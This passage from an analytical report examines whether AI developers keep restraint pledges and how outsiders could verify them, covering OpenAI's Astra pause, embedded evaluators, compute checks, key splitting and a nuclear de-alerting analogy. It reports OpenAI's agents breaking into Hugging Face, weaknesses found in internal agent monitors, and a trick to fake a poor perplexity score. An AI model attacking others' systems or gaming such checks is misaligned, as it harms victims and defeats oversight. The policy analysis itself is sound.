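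The order worked because, as far as anyone knows, Anthropic held the only copies of the weights. If the company had published them, it could not have switched the model off, and the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The order also left the weights where they were and allowed Anthropic's American employees to keep using both models.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework that if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", Fortune (2026) reported on July 25. OpenAI's models had by then broken into Hugging Face, and AI safety experts told the magazine that the company might already have reached that level.

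On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that it says took no part in the break-in, might have critical cybersecurity abilities. It told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had stopped.

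OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while staff did smaller ones and looked for better evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many other Astra jobs were also waiting until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules.

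OpenAI's two-week pause went further than its promise required in one respect, because it covered the latest models intended for release and not only Astra. But OpenAI fell short of the promise by continuing to train Astra.

OpenAI could defend this by arguing that Astra had not definitely reached the level at which the promise applies, since it wrote that the model "may" meet the Critical threshold. However, Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI could also argue that the framework required it to wait until it had *specified* suitable standards, which takes less time than putting them into practice. It had defined stricter security requirements within weeks and was still introducing them.

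Both arguments are consistent with the framework's wording, but most people who read "halt further development" would expect a company that could not rule out the Critical level to stop training the model altogether. When a danger is hard to measure, a promise that applies only once the company is sure could take effect too late to be useful.

OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The only public evidence for these burdens, and for the pause itself, is OpenAI's own account.

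It is also unclear how much the promise influenced the decision. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and OpenAI would have needed to secure its research systems even if it had never published a framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own post lists the incident as one of two developments behind them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the slowdown as fulfilling a long-standing promise to act if capabilities outran safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that he did so while OpenAI was rewriting the document that contained the promise.

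OpenAI paused first, although it had a reputation for being less cautious than Anthropic. That February, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. On August 14 it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By September 2 it had disclosed a temporary pause, and Nolan described it as the second of the leading developers to do so.

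### A risk analysis that came late

Anthropic probably committed a minor breach of one of its own rules in the spring. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires that, if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview met this description and published its assessment with the announcement on April 7.

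The same day, Anthropic wrote on the Project Glasswing page that many partners "have already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks". *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post comparing the company's documents, argues that the discussion was late because of this early use. Staff began using the model widely on February 24, so the delay was probably no more than six weeks.

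Access to the model was still private after April 7, when about 50 chosen organisations had it. In its *System Card*, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided to release the model to a small number of partners", and it treated that release as enough to require a discussion. This weakens a defence Anthropic could offer, that the duty begins with public deployment and that it had only let partners try this model in private. If the duty began only on April 7, when the main change was that the public found out, a developer could put off the analysis for as long as it kept a deployment secret. That would defeat much of the purpose of publishing the analysis.

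Waiting was defensible because publishing in March would have told attackers that a model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, when the partners had only begun looking for those flaws. The delay probably did little harm, since Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. However, partners were already using the model in those weeks, and outsiders could not check that conclusion when the analysis would have been most useful to them.

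Anthropic would have had to give up its secrecy to keep the rule. It lost very little by breaking it, because nobody outside the company and its partners could have noticed at the time. Critics could work out the timing only after Anthropic itself published the dates.

### The cases that reach the public

Companies have more reason to publicise restraint than a breach, so the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose developers make 20 promises that turn out to be against their interests, and they keep 12 and break 8. If they announce 9 of the promises they kept, and outsiders learn of 2 that they broke, developers will appear to have kept 9 of 11 promises, or 82%, when they really kept 60%.

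These numbers are invented, but the recent cases fit the pattern. Anthropic itself announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, and OpenAI announced its own pause. Even the evidence for the late risk analysis came from Anthropic's own pages. The Pentagon dispute is different because the Pentagon was angry and had its own reasons to talk.

Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon in February shows that a developer will not always yield when enough is at stake. But in the same month, under the same leaders, the company removed its promise to pause training unilaterally. Those leaders were evidently willing to suffer for a limit on surveillance and weapons, but not to stay bound to stop while their rivals went ahead. Someone who had seen only the refusal would have wrongly expected Anthropic to keep its promise to pause.

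Different people may also be in charge the next time Anthropic's restraint is tested. The company filed to sell shares to the public a few months after the refusal, and investors who buy them will have had no part in the decision to fight the Pentagon.

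## Ways to let outsiders check that a capability is not used

Most of what the public knows about developers' restraint comes from the developers. Outsiders could rely more on a promise if a breach were more likely to be discovered, had worse consequences for the developer once known, or took longer to carry out. Proposals for outside checks differ in which of these they change, and most help with only some pledges.

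### Evaluators with a company laptop

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

The consulting firm Accenture signed up first. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded there that nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators may see or how they should report, or settled how to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

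Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, had started to receive this access, and that SecureBio was also working as an evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

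METR had been inside Anthropic since August. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Their work revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates that no outsider could have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated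 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference matters because a doubling of the pace is one of the conditions that can trigger Anthropic's pledge to delay, and the private estimate was closer to a doubling than the public statement suggested.

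The public still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. The work had begun before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the findings harder to check but argued that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster.

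Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division is close to the most useful thing an evaluator could examine to find out whether a developer is really holding back.

METR had less evidence for its earlier reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared. In March 2026, METR (2026) read a later report without redactions and assessed what Anthropic had cut from the public version. As late as October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms let Anthropic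 veto publication, but the company made no redactions.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. In November METR added that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

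Money is less of a worry, because METR took no payment for the assessment, though it used free tokens, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR needs access from Anthropic, and it admits that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Amodei wants a federal law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, but this would answer the objection only if the law also stopped companies from choosing or dismissing their evaluators.

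Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views of both the company and the evaluators. Her criticism applies more to a pledge to delay until there is a "strong argument" for safety than to a pledge not to start pretraining before January, which an evaluator who can see the schedule of computing jobs might check in an afternoon.

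Such a check can be no more reliable than the records it uses. METR's list of publications includes three-week exercises in which testers found weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic (March) and OpenAI (October). Evaluators are also a security risk. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

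### Staff who report a breach

Employees see more than any visiting team. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the European Union, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026.

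The engineer who restarts a training run early is probably not a safety employee in SB 53's sense. She would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its published safety framework, so the general law should protect her if she reports a breach. It is less clear that it would protect her for reporting a broken promise from a chief executive's essay. SB 53 forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but somebody would have to persuade a court that the broken promise was one.

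A breach is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. Suppose each person who sees a breach has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10% with five witnesses and 87% with a hundred. A large training run involves many people, so relying on staff reports works much better for pledges about training than for detecting a quiet exemption for one customer. The shellfish toxin stayed in the CIA's vault for five years partly because only two or three people were cleared to know about it. Staff who own shares in the company also stand to lose money by exposing a breach.

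### Checks on computer use

A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Satellites can show the building and some of its power supply, but a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, so inspectors need information from the chips.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking developers' training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of its training runs to explain any snapshot an inspector retrieved, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

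Sampling lets an inspector check for a forbidden run without examining everything a developer computes. If the run takes up 5% of the developer's computing and the inspector examines 60 randomly chosen snapshots, the chance that at least one comes from that run is about 95%. If the run takes up only 1%, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector needs about 300 snapshots to get back to 95%. These figures assume that the inspector knows about every chip, because sampling can't find a run in a building that isn't on the inspector's list.

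By 2025 the research had moved from single verification schemes to layered ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) described six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested.

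The events of 2026 also suggest that computing may be the wrong thing to count. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from better algorithms, and that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. An inspector who looked only for runs above that threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Checks on chips can still help verify a promise not to do any large run for six weeks, but they do little to verify a promise not to make a model more capable, because a developer can do much of that work in smaller jobs.

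### Fines and lawsuits

If a large developer breaks its own published framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking a framework is not in itself a breach of the Act, but it weakens the defence of a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice, because signatories use their frameworks to show that they comply. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses to give it access to a model.

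Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion would gain $200 million by releasing a model a month before its framework allows. A single California penalty would equal only 0.5% of that gain, even if the state were certain to find out. The largest European fine would be $1.2 billion, enough to deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above one in six. California's penalty may still matter, because a public finding that the company broke its word could drive away customers.

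Penalties like these also depend on what the developer chose to write down. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, instead alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If a court accepts that argument, a developer could be liable for the harm its models do regardless of what it had promised, and could not avoid that liability by rewriting its framework.

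The suit could also make breaches easier to discover, since a court can order a company to hand over internal records. But courts are slow, and they usually require a plaintiff to show harm. A developer that secretly trained a model during a pause and kept it secure would have broken its promise without harming anyone who could sue.

The state rules may not last. According to Mowshowitz, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have replaced much of state AI law with federal rules.

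### Taking missiles off alert

Another approach is to make a breach slow to carry out, while accepting that outsiders will sometimes detect it late and punish it weakly. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued for this in *Scientific American* in November 1997, the month Clinton signed his directive. They wanted the United States and Russia to take missiles off alert, so that a launch would take hours or days instead of minutes.

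The United States had already done something similar with its Minuteman II missiles. After President George H. W. Bush's announcement in September 1991, crews stood down the 450 that the START I treaty would have eliminated anyway. They removed the panels that enabled a launch from the control centres and installed safety switches at the silos over a few days. Later they removed the warheads and missiles, and by the end of 1997 they had destroyed the last silo.

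In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) call this deactivation and distinguish it from de-alerting. A de-alerted missile remains part of the force, and its owner expects to be able to use it again, whereas nobody keeps crews trained or money set aside to bring a deactivated missile back. Bailey and Barish argue that most of what Blair and his colleagues proposed as de-alerting was actually early retirement.

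Their objections to true de-alerting vary with the method:

- Crews could store the warheads away from the missiles. Putting them back would take a long time and an observer could see it, but an enemy could destroy the few storage sites with a handful of weapons, and inspectors could never be sure that there were no spare warheads.
- Switches or missing batteries could disable the missiles. Crews could reverse this within hours, and inspectors would find it virtually impossible to verify.
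- Heavy objects could block the silo lids. Inspection would be cheap but not effective, and crews could quickly clear the lids with explosives.
- Submarines could go to sea without launch codes. They would then have to receive the codes over very slow radio links, perhaps after an attack had damaged the command system.

Bailey and Barish worried most about a crisis. If both sides had de-alerted, each would fear that the other could return its missiles to alert faster, and each would practise re-alerting quickly. They called this a "regeneration-of-arms race". A government that expected such a race might decide not to re-alert at all, because the attempt could look like preparation for an attack. They quote Senator Bob Smith, who concluded that de-alerting should count as "a permanent act of disarmament".

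A simple calculation shows how the race would work. Suppose one country starts to restore its missiles in secret and needs *a* hours. The other notices after *n* hours and then needs *b* hours. The first country is armed alone for

n + b − a

hours. If both need 24 hours and the second notices after four, the gap is four hours. If the first practises until it needs only 12, the gap grows to 16. The second country can close it to four again by getting down to 12 hours as well, but by then both have thrown away half of the delay they had agreed on.

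The danger depends on what the first country could do during the gap. If it could destroy the other's whole force, even a four-hour gap would be intolerable. But American submarines at sea would survive, and Warner had told the Senate a few months earlier that the United States did not rely on launch on warning. If that was true, slowing down the silo missiles would take away only an option the country said it could do without. Bailey and Barish are more persuasive about submarines, which the country does rely on, and about verification. They recommend visits between officers, a direct line between commanders and advance notice of exercises. These steps would reduce misunderstandings, but the missiles could still be launched as quickly as before.

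### Deleting, dividing and delaying

Deleting a model's weights is the AI counterpart of destroying a missile. Anthropic once promised to do this with any model it could not secure. Deletion is expensive to reverse at first, because the developer has to train the model again, but the expense shrinks quickly. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that cost $60 million to train would cost $10 million to replace after a year and less than $2 million after two.

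Deletion is also very hard to prove. Bailey and Barish thought it impossible to rule out a hidden stock of warheads, which take up space and contain rare materials. A copy of the weights is easier to hide because it fits on ordinary storage drives. An evaluator can watch engineers erase a file and confirm that the known backups are gone, but must still take the company's word that there are no others.

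A developer could instead keep the weights but give up sole control of them. It would encrypt the file and divide the key among several holders, such as the company, an evaluator and a government agency. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key. If the secret is the number 7, the developer can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and give three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Using a parabola instead of a line would require three people. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

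Nuclear forces already follow the same principle. American launch crews keep their codes in a safe that two people must open together, and according to Bailey and Barish, Russia requires three people. Unlike a missile, a model is useful to its owner every day, and someone has to reassemble the key to run it. The decrypted weights are then in the memory of the company's own machines, where a determined administrator might copy them. Dividing the key therefore suits a model that a developer has promised to shelve, but is little help with one that staff may use for some purposes and not others.

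Checking a fixed waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, takes no special technology, but an outsider needs to know when training ended and when the forbidden use began. METR obtained similar information at Anthropic, where it learned when models, including some the company never released, became available to most employees. But the developer decides when a model counts as finished. It could delay the start of the waiting period by announcing the date late, or use a model for research while calling it unfinished. A waiting period also doesn't slow a developer that decides to break it, unless someone else holds part of the key until the last day.

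### Whether a paused developer would race to resume

Two developers that have paused are in some ways like two countries that have de-alerted their missiles. If one resumes in secret, its head start is the time the other takes to notice plus the time it takes to restart. If the other notices after 60 days and needs 10 days to restart, the head start is 70 days. Practising until it can restart in one day would cut the head start by nine days, while halving the time it takes to notice would cut it by 30. A paused developer would therefore gain much more from better monitoring than from faster restarts, which is the reverse of what Bailey and Barish feared for missiles.

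Developers also don't need drills to stay ready. Missile crews who never practise restoring their weapons lose the skill, but a developer's engineers stay in practice while they are still fine-tuning models and serving customers. Anthropic's transfer of staff to security work is a small step towards deactivation, because rebuilding the teams they left will take time.

Companies would more likely compete over what they have ready on the day they resume. During a pause, a company can buy chips, clean data and test ideas on small models, so that its next run is larger and better than the one it postponed. If the end date is known, every company can prepare for the same day. A limit on computing in the months after the pause would reduce the incentive to prepare in this way, but only if inspectors could check compliance.

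Developers have a weaker incentive to move first than countries with nuclear missiles do, because a company that falls 70 days behind can usually catch up, while a country can't launch missiles it has already lost. That might change. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, and if models become good enough at this to cripple a rival's computers, a short lead could start to offer the same advantage as a first strike.

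### A limit needs a measure

On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each step. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

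To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability p that the model assigned to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. Perplexity is the average of 1/p, using the kind of average that multiplies the N values together and takes the N-th root:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, its uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

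Perplexity has advantages as a basis for an agreement. It is a single number, takes little compute to measure, and has no ceiling like that of older benchmarks, which become useless once models answer nearly everything correctly. But it is an awkward measure of distance from human ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at the task than even fairly small models of the time. Models passed people on this measure years before they could do most office work, so human-level perplexity doesn't help in deciding where to set the limit.

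Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, or training by rewards. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

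Kaplan also thought the measure easy to game. Developers would want a bad score on this test, and a bad score is easier to fake than a good one. If a developer halves every probability its model assigns and gives the other half to a nonsense word that never appears in the test, the perplexity exactly doubles. When customers use the model, the software ignores the nonsense word, so the answers are the same as before. An evaluator with access to the weights would catch this crude trick, but might not notice if the developer had trained the model to predict the test passages slightly badly.

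Compliance with the speed limits that Amodei wants in federal law would also be hard to measure. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law had limited developers to double their earlier pace, eleven weeks of work by evaluators inside Anthropic would not have settled whether the company was breaking it. A developer that wants to be believed would do better to make promises about dates, customer lists or the start of a training run, which are much easier to check than how capable a model is.

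| Measure | What it changes | Pledges it could help verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Chance of detection | Pauses in training, limits on internal use, private access for customers | The company can redact evidence, refuse requests or end the arrangement |
| Protection for staff who report | Chance of detection | Pauses in training and other pledges whose breach many people would see | Few witnesses to a small breach; weak cover for promises outside the framework |
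| Checks on computer use | Chance of detection | A promise not to do a large training run | Unlisted chips, and progress that needs little extra computing |
| Fines for breaking a framework | Penalty | None alone; they add to the cost of breaking a written pledge | Small in California, and the developer writes the pledge |
| Liability for harm | Penalty, and some detection through court records | None directly | Arrives late, and only if someone suffers harm |
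| Deleting weights | Reversal cost | A promise to give up a model for good | Nobody can prove that no copy remains, and retraining gets cheaper |
| Dividing the key to the weights | Reversal cost and chance of detection | A promise to shelve a finished model | Stops protecting the weights once the model is running |
| Fixed waiting period | Reversal cost, if an outsider holds part of the key | A promise to delay release or a particular internal use | The developer decides when the clock starts |
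| Limit on perplexity | Chance of detection | A promise not to train a model beyond a certain level | Misses other gains in ability and is easy to game |
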